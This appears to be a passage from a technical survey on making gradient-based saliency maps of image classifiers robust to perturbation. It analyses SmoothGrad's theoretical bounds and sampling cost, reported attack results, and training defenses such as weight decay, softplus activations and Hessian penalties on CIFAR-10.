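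The formula also allows a rough comparison of commonly used settings. For a neuron with a weight vector of length 1 and pixels between 0 and 1, noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.2 corresponds to a β between about 17 and 9. The β of around 1 that Dombrowski and colleagues recommend corresponds to a σ of 1.74, well over the full range of a pixel. But if the weight vector has length 10, a σ of 0.2 corresponds to a β of about 0.9. The σ equivalent to a given β therefore varies across a network with the length of each neuron's weight vector.

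SmoothGrad and softplus also behave differently in deeper networks. With σ = 1.74 and an input of 1, SmoothGrad gives a chain of 16 ReLU neurons a slope of 0.72, the same as for a single neuron. The softplus chain with β = 1 had a slope of 0.15 at that input. SmoothGrad avoids this drop because it smooths the whole network's function once, rather than at each neuron.

Dombrowski and colleagues still found the two kinds of map visually similar in deep networks. They also recovered the original map from a manipulated image by raising σ, averaging over only 10 copies.

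### A bound too loose for real attacks

Blurring makes the input Hessian finite, and Wang and colleagues calculate how large it can be. Differentiating the blurred model twice gives

H_σ(x) = E[(εεᵀ − σ²I) g(x + ε)] / σ⁴,

where I is the identity matrix. If the size of g never exceeds F, each of the two terms contributes at most F/σ² in any direction. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is therefore at most 2F/σ² in size, and so is the map's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between the change in the map and the change in the image. Doubling the noise cuts the bound to a quarter.

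The result applies to any architecture, provided the output is bounded. A class probability is bounded, with F = 1, but the raw score before the final softmax layer generally is not, because it can grow without limit in a ReLU network.

With F = 1, σ = 0.2 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the constant is 50. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length about 12, and the bound on the map's change is about 600. But a blurred model with outputs of size at most F can't have a gradient longer than √(2/π)·F/σ, which is about 4 here, so any two of its gradients differ by at most 8. The first bound is tighter only for perturbations shorter than 0.16, or about a tenth of one gray level per pixel if the attacker spreads the change evenly.

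The failure occurs because the two images are far apart relative to the noise. They lie 12 apart, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 along the direction of the attack. The noisy copies of one image are therefore about 60 standard deviations from those of the other, and the two averages cover regions with practically no images in common. If the maps still agree, it is because the network behaves similarly on average in both regions. No bound based only on F and σ can establish that similarity.

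Agarwal and colleagues base their bound on G, the maximum length of the unaveraged gradient, so their approach also works for raw scores. They give G/(2σ) as the Lipschitz constant of the averaged gradient, which is slightly too small. For g(x) = |x|, where G = 1, the averaged slope changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ near zero. Replacing their constant with 0.8·G/σ gives a valid bound. At σ = 0.2, this bound is informative for input changes of length up to 0.5, still far below 12.

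Wang and colleagues also prove that SmoothGrad's bound is smaller than the plain gradient's once σ is large enough. Both bounds are upper limits, so this does not show that SmoothGrad's actual worst case is lower. SmoothGrad does have a clear advantage for very small perturbations, because a ReLU network's gradient jumps at every kink and has no finite Lipschitz constant there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* accordingly treats Lipschitz stability as the remedy for attribution attacks and describes SmoothGrad as an approximation to it.

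These bounds also limit only absolute curvature. Averaging gradients that point in different directions makes the averaged gradient smaller, so relative curvature may fall less than the Hessian does.

In experiments, more noise generally makes the maps more stable. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, and the maps became steadily less sensitive to perturbations, while infidelity first fell and then rose. As Wang and colleagues point out, that work samples its perturbations at random, so the result describes robustness to random noise, not to attacks.

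### Sampling error and cost

A SmoothGrad map averages a limited number of gradients, n, so it differs from the blurred model's exact gradient. The typical error is a single gradient's fluctuation divided by √n. Averaging 50 noisy copies reduces the error to about a seventh of that fluctuation, and halving the remaining error takes 200 copies.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, calculated how many copies a guarantee would need. They rescaled each gradient map to run from 0 to 1 and asked for an error margin that would hold for all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image at once, with 95% probability. The margin is

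√(ln(2d/0.05) / (2n)),

where d is the number of values. With 50 copies it is 0.395, which is useless on a scale of 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies it is 0.031. Even then their guarantees for ordinary SmoothGrad were too weak to use, so they designed Sparsified SmoothGrad, a variant built for certified guarantees.

Such margins assume the worst case. Agarwal and colleagues derived a similar requirement but found that SmoothGrad stabilized in practice with far fewer samples than the theory required. A stable average can still describe the original network poorly. *SAM* (2020) found that as the number of samples grew, a ResNet classifier's map came to resemble that of a different, more robust classifier.

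If the defender reuses the same 50 noise images every time, the saliency map is a fixed function of the input. It still jumps whenever a noisy copy crosses a kink, but each jump is a fiftieth as large as it would be for that copy alone. An attacker who knows the noise can target this function directly. Drawing fresh noise for each map prevents this, but the map then differs slightly each time.

The extra passes add computation for the attacker as well as the defender. A 50-step attack on a map averaged over 50 copies has to differentiate 2,500 gradients, compared with 50 for an attack on the plain map.

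### Attacks on ordinary networks

Wang and colleagues attacked averaged maps on networks that had no special training. They used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and Flower (a set of flower photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels) and a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They took 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and Flower, and 1,000 from ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and their own variant, Uniform Gradient, which averages the gradient over points drawn uniformly from within a chosen radius of the input. They used 50 samples for Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient. In the attacks, they multiplied the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient maps by the input.

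The top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues and the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues each ran for 50 steps, aimed directly at each type of map. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 gray levels out of 255. The reported result for each similarity measure is the area under the curve of average score against the base-2 logarithm of the attack size. The range from 2 to 16 spans three doublings, so dividing an area by three gives an average score.

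The areas for cosine distance, where lower means more robust to the attack, were as follows. (The Flower rows come from scores that the paper labels as a second set of rank correlations but that are evidently cosine distances.)

| Dataset and attack | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-k | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
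| Flower, top-k | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Flower, targeted | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, top-k | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The gain is large on ImageNet. Under the top-k attack, the average cosine distance was 0.31 for the plain gradient, 0.16 for SmoothGrad and 0.14 for Uniform Gradient. The share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that stayed in the top 1,000 after the attack rose from 24% for the plain gradient to 46% for SmoothGrad and 51% for Uniform Gradient. The four methods rank in the same order on rank correlation and on the shift in the map's center of mass.

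On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the measure. Under the top-k attack, Integrated Gradients had the best cosine distance and rank correlation, SmoothGrad had the smallest shift in the center of mass, and Uniform Gradient kept the most of the 20 highest-scoring pixels. SmoothGrad had the lowest rank correlation of the four methods, including the plain gradient. Uniform Gradient's overlap score corresponds to keeping an average of 98% of the top 20 pixels, compared with 17% for the plain gradient. This is hard to reconcile with its cosine distance, which was almost as bad as the plain gradient's.

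Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad suits small images and Uniform Gradient large ones, but their noise settings make this difficult to judge. On the two smaller datasets, SmoothGrad's noise had a standard deviation of up to about 25 gray levels, while Uniform Gradient's radius of 4 gave each pixel a standard deviation of only about 2.3. On ImageNet, the standard deviations were about 51 and 29. Uniform Gradient may have done poorly on small images mainly because it used so little noise.

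A reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues objected that the results had no measure of variability. Differences as small as 0.60 versus 0.62 on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance. The ImageNet differences are more credible because they are much larger and appear under both attacks.

### Attacks aimed at the plain gradient

Wang and colleagues used the mass-center attack to test how far attacks on the plain gradient carry over to other maps. On the ImageNet images, the areas for cosine distance were 1.01 for the plain gradient, 0.79 for Integrated Gradients, 0.47 for SmoothGrad and 0.41 for Uniform Gradient. The order was the same on the other three measures. Integrated Gradients does not smooth the network around the input, so a perturbation that exploits local kinks can still affect it.

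These scores are almost the same as those from the direct attacks. SmoothGrad scored 0.47 when the attacker ignored it, and 0.49 and 0.47 when the attacker targeted it. The comparison is rough because the attacks and the sets of images differ, but an attacker who targets the averaged map should do noticeably more damage. Either little further damage was possible, or 50 steps were too few to cause it.

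Sampling error may also account for part of the distance. Suppose the variance of the individual noisy gradients around their mean is v times the mean's squared length, and each map averages n of them. Two maps of the same unaltered image, each made with fresh noise, then have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + v/n). With v = 10 and n = 50, the cosine distance is 0.17, about the same as SmoothGrad's average under attack on ImageNet. This value of v is only illustrative, but sampling error alone could produce a distance of this size.

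The direct attacks by Dombrowski and colleagues are better evidence because they ran for 1,500 steps, 30 times as many, and SmoothGrad still resisted them better than the plain gradient did. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, instead used more samples, averaging 300 gradients taken at points in a ball of radius 0.5 around each CIFAR-10 image. They attacked the averaged map of a ResNet-18 directly and limited the total length of the perturbation.

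On a network with ordinary training, averaging improved the plain gradient slightly. Top-k overlap rose from 0.34 to 0.39, and Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how two maps order each pair of pixels, rose from 0.15 to 0.17. Averaging helped Integrated Gradients more, raising its rank correlation from 0.17 to 0.38.

The amount of noise probably matters too. In 3,072 dimensions, sampling from a ball of radius 0.5 gives the noise in each value a standard deviation of only 0.009. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is less than a tenth of the lowest noise level that Smilkov and colleagues recommended. The result shows that averaging many samples gives little protection when the noise is this weak. It does not show how well averaging with stronger noise would withstand the same attack.

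Wang and Kong also derive a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the original and attacked maps, but it does not hold in general. The bound is always positive, but the averaged gradients on opposite sides of a V-shaped dip can point in opposite directions, giving a similarity of −1.

Averaging did not consistently help networks that already had robust training. With IG-NORM training, which penalizes changes in the Integrated Gradients map, the plain gradient's top-k overlap under attack was 0.66, nearly twice the ordinary network's, and averaging lowered it to 0.63. With TRADES, which trains the network to keep its predictions stable under attack, averaging lowered the overlap from 0.65 to 0.61. In these tests, robust training improved the maps' resistance to attack far more than averaging did.

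## Training with weight decay, softplus and a Hessian penalty on CIFAR-10

β-smoothing and SmoothGrad leave the network as it is and explain a smoother surrogate. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues change the training instead, so that the network itself curves less. The saliency map is then the exact gradient of the model that makes the predictions, and it has full fidelity to that model. Any cost shows up in accuracy.

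The CIFAR-10 networks are trained with weight decay, softplus in place of ReLU, and a penalty on the input Hessian, separately and together. Each technique is meant to reduce the Hessian's norm, which limits how much the gradient can change when the input changes.

### How the weights enter the Hessian

In a fully connected network with L layers, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies an activation function. S₁ and S₂ are upper bounds on the absolute values of the activation's first and second derivatives. By the chain rule, the input gradient is a product that includes each layer's weights and activation derivatives once, so its length is at most S₁^L · ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm.

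As in the three-layer bound for β-smoothing, differentiating the product again gives one term for each layer m, which contains that layer's second derivatives. The chain rule also brings in the derivative of layer m's input, which contains the weights of layers 1 to m once more. Those weights therefore appear twice in the term, and the weights of the higher layers appear once:

‖H‖ ≤ Σₘ S₁^(L+m−2) · S₂ · ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖² · ‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖,

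with m running from 1 to L. For softplus, S₁ is 1 and S₂ is β/4.

Weight decay lowers the norms in this formula, and a smaller β lowers S₂. Lowering the norms has a larger effect because they are multiplied together. In a six-layer network, halving every norm divides each term by at least 128. But it also divides the upper bound on the gradient's length by 64, so much of the reduction in the Hessian may come from a shorter gradient.

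Weight decay reduces the Hessian norm of actual networks far less than it reduces the bound. With β = 10, the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy above 86% cut the average weight norm from 30.0 to 4.8 and the Hessian norm from 504 to 9.5, a factor of 53. If every layer's norm had shrunk in the same proportion as the average, the bound would have fallen by a factor of more than 300,000. The formula is useful for identifying which quantities to reduce, but not for predicting a given network's curvature.

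### Counting kinks in a ReLU network

For ReLU, S₂ is infinite and the bound fails. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore add up the jumps in the gradient at the kinks, as in the two-neuron example. For a path along which the output stays constant, they prove

‖∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x)‖² ≤ K · ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖² ⋯ ‖W_L‖²,

where K is the number of kinks the path crosses. When a neuron switches on or off, the gradient gains or loses the contributions of all the routes through that neuron. The slopes are at most 1, so no single jump can be longer than P, the product of the weight norms. In the two-neuron network, both layers have norm √2, so P is 2. The path crosses two kinks, which gives a limit of 2.83 on the change in the gradient. The true change is 1.41.

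Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that weight decay certifiably improves robustness for ReLU networks too. The theorem supports this only in a weak sense, because the number of kinks does not matter. Each entry of the gradient is a sum over all routes from one pixel to the output. A route contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are on, and zero otherwise. Between any two images, a route's contribution can therefore change by at most the size of that product, and the whole gradient can change by at most P, however many kinks the path between the images crosses.

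P is also the upper limit that the weights place on the gradient's length. So once the path crosses a kink, the theorem guarantees only that the change is at most P, however small the perturbation. Halving the last layer's weights halves P, but it also halves the gradient at every image, so the pattern in the saliency map remains as fragile as before.

### Estimating the Hessian norm from one random vector

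The third defense adds the Hessian's size directly to the training loss:

loss = L₀ + ζ Σ ‖H(x)‖²,

where L₀ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over the training images and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing H exactly takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 passes for a single CIFAR-10 image. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, a 2022 paper that compares several such defenses, uses the exact norm only on three tabular datasets for this reason.

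Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the norm instead. They draw a vector v of independent standard Gaussian values and compute v·∇g(x), which is a single number. Differentiating that number with respect to the image gives Hv, and the squared length of Hv is the estimate. It is correct on average because the expected value of vⱼvₖ is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise, so the cross terms vanish:

E‖Hv‖² = Σ Hᵢⱼ Hᵢₖ E[vⱼvₖ] = Σ Hᵢⱼ² = ‖H‖².

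Each estimate takes two backward passes, regardless of image size. Training must also differentiate the estimate with respect to the weights, which adds computation. The method needs a smooth activation because a ReLU network's Hessian is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty would have nothing to reduce.

Estimating the Hessian norm with a single random vector gave a relative error of only about 6%, so Dombrowski and colleagues use one vector per image. The small error also suggests that the Hessian acts along many directions. If it acted equally strongly along k directions, the estimate of ‖H‖² would have a relative standard deviation of √(2/k), which is 141% for k = 1. An error of 6% in the norm would require k to be roughly 100.

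That would limit an attacker's advantage. With 100 equally strong directions, the best small perturbation changes the gradient five to six times as much as random noise of the same size, compared with 55 times when a single direction dominates. This is only a rough guide, because real Hessians do not have equally strong directions.

The estimator also shows that the penalty trains the network to keep its gradient stable under slight Gaussian noise. Noise with standard deviation σ changes the gradient by about σHv, and the expected squared length of this change is σ²‖H‖², which is proportional to the penalty. Dombrowski and colleagues also evaluate their networks with Gaussian noise, so training with the penalty comes close to training directly for the evaluation.

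### One small network in 145 settings

All the experiments use the same small convolutional network. It has four convolutional layers, with max pooling after the second and fourth, followed by two fully connected layers. The first fully connected layer contains 94% of the network's 1.1 million weights.

Dombrowski and colleagues trained it with stochastic gradient descent for at most 200 epochs and did no further tuning. Weight decay changes each update to

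w → w − α(∂L₀/∂w + λw),

where α is the learning rate, so every step also shrinks each weight slightly. They used five values of λ: 0, 5e-5, 5e-4, 5e-3 and 1e-2. (The notation 5e-4 means 0.0005.) For each λ they trained one ReLU network and 28 softplus networks, which combined four values of β with seven values of ζ. This makes 5 ReLU and 140 softplus settings.

They then added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and compared the gradient maps before and after. The noise level ν, which is the standard deviation as a share of the full pixel range, was 0.005, 0.01 or 0.025. The largest is about 6 gray levels out of 255. Before comparing two maps, they summed the absolute values over the three color channels and scaled each map to a total of 1. The resulting PCC measures only how similar the patterns are, regardless of the gradients' signs and length.

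The table gives the results at ν = 0.025, averaged over the test images.

| λ | Activation | ζ | Hessian norm | Accuracy | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 0 | – | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| 5e-5 | ReLU | 0 | – | 86.38% | 0.36 |
| 5e-4 | ReLU | 0 | – | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| 5e-3 | ReLU | 0 | – | 86.10% | 0.62 |
| 1e-2 | ReLU | 0 | – | 81.41% | 0.64 |
| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 91.7 | 88.84% | 0.49 |
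| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 5 | 0 | 59.6 | 88.76% | 0.53 |
| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 1 | 0 | 28.5 | 86.80% | 0.63 |
| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 0.5 | 0 | 16.8 | 85.36% | 0.67 |
| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 10 | 1e-7 | 35.5 | 88.96% | 0.62 |
| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 10 | 1e-6 | 17.7 | 88.24% | 0.73 |
| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 10 | 1e-5 | 7.3 | 87.61% | 0.83 |
| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 10 | 1e-4 | 3.1 | 86.54% | 0.88 |
| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 10 | 1e-3 | 1.1 | 84.80% | 0.90 |
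| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 10 | 1e-2 | 0.4 | 82.72% | 0.90 |

### Where stability is free

The ReLU network with λ = 5e-4, which has 88.63% accuracy and a PCC of 0.45, is a fairer baseline than the network in the first row. The first-row network was trained without weight decay, which few people would do because weight decay is a standard way to improve accuracy on new images. Compared with that network, almost none of the changes appear to reduce accuracy. Even the network with ζ = 1e-4 is more accurate, and its PCC is 0.88 instead of 0.32.

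Compared with that baseline, softplus with β = 10 or 5 raises the PCC a little without reducing accuracy. Adding the weakest Hessian penalty raises the PCC to 0.62, again with no loss of accuracy. With ζ = 1e-6, the PCC reaches 0.73 and accuracy falls by 0.4 points, hardly more than the uncertainty from testing on 10,000 images. The loss becomes clear at ζ = 1e-5, where it reaches a full point. Increasing ζ from 1e-3 to 1e-2 lowers accuracy by another two points without raising the PCC.

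Weight decay and softplus reduce accuracy sooner than the Hessian penalty does. Raising the weight decay λ from 5e-4 to 5e-3 lifts the ReLU network's PCC from 0.45 to 0.62 but lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. Doubling λ from there lowers accuracy by another 4.7 points and raises the PCC by only 0.02. Softplus with β = 1 reaches a PCC of 0.63, about the same as the weakest Hessian penalty with β = 10, but its accuracy is about two points lower. If extra training time is acceptable, the Hessian penalty is the best of the three on this test.

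Dombrowski and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so small differences in accuracy mean little. The run with λ = 1e-2, β = 10 and ζ = 1e-7 reached 64.43%, while otherwise identical runs with ζ = 0 and ζ = 1e-6 reached 80.44% and 79.77%. A penalty weaker than ζ = 1e-6 can hardly have caused such a drop, so that run probably trained badly. The gains in PCC are more credible because they recur across many settings.

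The benefit of softplus also depends on how much noise the test adds. Without weight decay, replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 5 raises the PCC from 0.73 to 0.88 at the lowest noise level, but only from 0.32 to 0.39 at the highest. Softplus with β = 5 spreads most of ReLU's abrupt change in slope over inputs between −0.6 and 0.6. Weak noise moves a neuron's input only part of the way across that range, but strong noise can move it all the way across, which changes the slope almost as much as it would with ReLU. With β = 1 the range is five times wider, and the PCC at the highest noise level rises to 0.61.

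### Other explanation methods

Dombrowski and colleagues also compared the undefended network with a network trained with λ = 5e-4, β = 10 and ζ = 1e-6 on five explanation methods. These are the PCC values at ν = 0.025:

| Method | Undefended | All three defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
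| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Every explanation method improves, although the Hessian penalty targets only the plain gradient. This is an advantage of changing the network, since a defender doesn't have to know which method someone will later use to explain it. The gains are smallest for guided backpropagation and LRP, which were already stable.

Weight decay also helps attribution methods that remove features and observe how the prediction changes. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) studied these methods, including one that uses Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all possible sets of other features. The stability of these scores depends on how fast the output can change, not on how fast the gradient can, but products of weight norms limit both. On wine-quality data and MNIST, stronger weight decay made the Shapley values change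 less when the researchers perturbed the input.

However, Lin and colleagues measured the size of that change, which would also shrink if all the scores became smaller. The PCC in the CIFAR-10 experiment does not depend on the scores' overall scale, so it gives stronger evidence that weight decay makes the pattern of scores more stable.

### Noise in place of an attack

Dombrowski and colleagues use random noise, which they call adversarial. The table therefore does not show how much a defense would hinder an attacker, who could look for the directions in which curvature remains high.

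A high PCC under noise does not guarantee that a saliency method will resist a targeted attack. LRP was the most stable method under noise, with a PCC of 0.91 even on the undefended network, yet the 2019 targeted attacks also worked on LRP maps, although they were run on a different network, VGG-16.

Laplace noise gave nearly the same results as Gaussian noise, although it has more large values. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few random pixels fully black or white, reduced the benefit of softplus and the Hessian penalty. At its lowest level, it changed only three pixels per image. The benefit was probably smaller because a large change to a few pixels can move the image well beyond the small neighborhood that the Hessian describes.

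Some later evidence suggests that training with a smoother activation also helps against attacks. Using a ResNet-50 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, searched for the perturbation that changed the direction of the gradient map most while leaving the output nearly unchanged. Their score runs from 0 for identical directions to about 2 for opposite ones. Training with a smoother activation lowered the average score from 0.61 to 0.10, while accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. This supports the idea behind the softplus rows of the CIFAR-10 table but doesn't confirm the specific numbers in them.

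### Why β alone does not fix the curvature

As with β-smoothing, the value of β means little without the weights. In a network trained with β = 10, one can multiply the first-layer weights and all the hidden biases by 10, divide the last-layer weights by 10, and set β to 1 without changing the output for any image. The gradient and Hessian also stay the same, so the saliency maps are just as easy to disturb.

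The layer-by-layer bound shows the same cancellation. If the last layer has no activation, as in the CIFAR-10 network, the first layer's norm is squared and contributes a factor of 100, while the last layer and S₂ each contribute a factor of 1/10. So training with a small β would achieve nothing if the network learned larger first-layer weights to compensate.

Dombrowski and colleagues raise this problem themselves and argue that training does not produce these rescaled networks. Without weight decay, the average weight norm was 30.0 at β = 10 and 27.8 at β = 1. When they converted trained networks from one β to another by hand, the average norm rose and the layers' norms became more uneven. The largest norm also moved out of the fifth layer, where it had been in every trained network they examined.

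The Hessian norms support their reply. Without weight decay, the norm fell from 504 at β = 10 to 59 at β = 1, a factor of 8.5. The bound predicts a factor of 10 if the weights stay the same, so training undid little of the smoothing. With weight decay (λ = 5e-4), the same change in β reduced the norm by a factor of only 3.2. The weights may have partly compensated in that case, since an average over six layers could hide a change in the first layer.

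The reply is based on one architecture and one training procedure. Other initial weights, learning rates or input scales could lead to a different balance between layers, so a β of 1 might not give the same protection in another network. Someone who uses this defense should measure the trained network's curvature rather than rely on β.

### A smaller Hessian with a less stable map

The Hessian norm alone does not seem to determine how stable the saliency maps are. Two of the softplus networks with β = 10 have similar Hessian norms and accuracies but different PCCs. The one trained with λ = 5e-3 and no Hessian penalty has a norm of 9.5, an accuracy of 86.13% and a PCC of 0.64. The one trained with ζ = 1e-5 and no weight decay has a norm of 8.5, an accuracy of 85.56% and a PCC of 0.84.

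The mismatch is systematic. With β = 10 and ζ = 1e-5 held fixed, stronger weight decay gives the following results at ν = 0.025:

| λ | Hessian norm | Average weight norm | Accuracy | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 20.6 | 85.56% | 0.84 |
| 5e-5 | 8.2 | 17.3 | 85.87% | 0.84 |
| 5e-4 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 87.61% | 0.83 |
| 5e-3 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 85.59% | 0.72 |
| 1e-2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 79.87% | 0.69 |

From top to bottom, the Hessian norm falls by more than two thirds while the maps become less stable. With this penalty, a moderate weight decay λ improves accuracy by two points and leaves the PCC almost unchanged, but a larger λ makes the maps worse. Dombrowski and colleagues' conclusion that combining their methods brings the most benefit therefore holds here only up to a moderate λ.

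This is probably because weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian, while the PCC depends on curvature relative to the gradient. A rough calculation suggests that a gradient about 40% shorter in the first network of the pair would explain the gap between 0.64 and 0.84, assuming the change caused by noise is unrelated to the original map.

For a single softplus neuron with output a · softplus(w·x), the gradient has length |a|‖w‖ times the softplus's slope, and the Hessian has norm |a|‖w‖² times the softplus's second derivative. The ratio of the Hessian norm to the gradient length doesn't depend on a and is at most β‖w‖. Shrinking the incoming weights w therefore makes the saliency map's pattern more stable, while shrinking the outgoing weight a reduces the Hessian without any benefit to the map. Weight decay shrinks both. Training with the Hessian penalty can also shrink a,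 but the high PCC values show that in these networks the penalty did more than scale down the output.

Dombrowski and colleagues do not report the gradient's length, so their results can't confirm this explanation. The Hessian norm also doesn't account for jumps in the gradient at the two max-pooling layers, and this omission could affect one network more than another.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) measured both Hessian norm and gradient length in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet-18 with softplus and weight decay on CIFAR-100 and compared it with a nearly ReLU-like network that used softplus with β = 1,000. The smoother network had an average Hessian norm of 1,053, compared with 6,062 for the other network, and an average gradient length of 18.1, compared with 19.7. Relative curvature fell from 271 to 70, so the smaller Hessian did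 not come from a shorter gradient. Accuracy was the same to within 0.02 points. All their networks used some weight decay, so the smoother activation probably caused most of the difference in curvature.

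## Penalizing the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a ReLU network

The Hessian penalty in the CIFAR-10 experiments needs a smooth activation such as softplus. Wang and colleagues designed a penalty called Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR) for networks that keep ReLU. During training, SSR lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues penalize the Hessian of the class score. Like the other training defenses, SSR can reduce accuracy but does not reduce fidelity.

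### Why the largest eigenvalue

To first order, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by Hδ. A Hessian has eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and it multiplies the part of δ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue ξᵢ. The gradient therefore changes most when δ lies entirely along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in size. If δ can have any length up to r, then

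max ‖∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x)‖ ≈ r · max |ξᵢ|.

SSR adds this eigenvalue to the training loss for each image:

loss = L₀ + κ · s · ξ_max(x).

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, κ sets the strength of the penalty, and s is a constant that brings the eigenvalue to roughly the same scale as L₀.

The Frobenius norm that Dombrowski and colleagues penalize is √(Σ ξᵢ²), which includes every eigenvalue. A Hessian with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10 and one with 100 eigenvalues of 1 both have a Frobenius norm of 10, so random noise typically changes the two gradients equally. But an attacker who finds the best direction can change the first gradient ten times as much as the second. So in principle, SSR targets attacks rather than the random noise that the Frobenius penalty targets.

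Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, had already penalized the curvature of the loss to protect predictions against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to change the predicted class. The penalty protected predictions about as well as adversarial training, which trains the network on such images. They found this somewhat surprising because earlier researchers had attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear.

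### Where a ReLU network's loss curves

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. In a ReLU network the logits are linear inside each region, but softmax and the logarithm are curved, so the loss has a nonzero Hessian even there.

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived a formula for it. Let W be the matrix whose columns w₁, w₂, … are the gradients of the logits, p the list of class probabilities, and y a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the loss is

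∇ℓ = W(p − y).

Inside a region W is constant, so only p changes with the image. The derivative of the probabilities with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Applying the chain rule once more gives

H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so its largest eigenvalue is also the largest in absolute value. Training can lower that eigenvalue because W depends on the network's weights.

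For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 rows and columns, but we can find its largest eigenvalue without building it. Factoring diag(p) − ppᵀ as MMᵀ and setting B = WM gives H = BBᵀ. The matrix BᵀB has the same nonzero eigenvalues as H but only one row per class, so it is 10 by 10 for CIFAR-10.

Computing W takes one backward pass per logit, so computation time grows with the number of classes. For a ResNet-50 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Singla and colleagues took about 4.2 seconds per image to decompose the Hessian on one graphics card. At that speed, one pass over a million training images would take about seven weeks. Wang and colleagues tested SSR only on CIFAR-10.

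### An example with two classes

With two classes, let p be the probability of the first class and u = w₁ − w₂ the difference between the logit gradients. The formula reduces to

H = p(1 − p) u uᵀ.

The Hessian H has only one nonzero eigenvalue, p(1 − p)‖u‖², and its eigenvector points along u. For a two-pixel image with w₁ = (2, 1) and w₂ = (0, −1), u = w₁ − w₂ = (2, 2) and ‖u‖² = 8. When p = 0.5, all four entries of H are 1 and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The largest eigenvalue falls to 0.72 at p = 0.9, 0.08 at p = 0.99 and 0.008 at p = 0.999. Images that the network classifies very confidently therefore contribute almost nothing to the penalty.

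Suppose the first class is correct and p = 0.5. The gradient of the loss is then (−1, −1). Moving the image by 0.1 along the eigenvector changes the gradient to about (−0.86, −0.86), which is shorter but points in the same direction, so a map drawn from it would show the same pattern. With two classes, the pattern never changes inside a region, because the loss gradient there is always a multiple of u. The eigenvalue measures how fast the map fades or brightens, not how fast its pattern changes.

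With more classes, the pattern can change somewhat because the balance among the competing classes can shift. But Singla and colleagues prove that with many classes and a confident prediction, the Hessian has essentially one dominant direction, which is nearly parallel to the loss gradient. Their proof assumes that the other classes share the remaining probability evenly. With ten classes under the same assumption, the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is almost ten times each of the other nonzero eigenvalues. If the logit gradients are orthogonal and equally long, H has the same ratio, and the dominant change in the loss gradient again affects only its length.

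### What the penalty leaves out

For a smooth network, the full Hessian of the loss is

W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) Hₖ,

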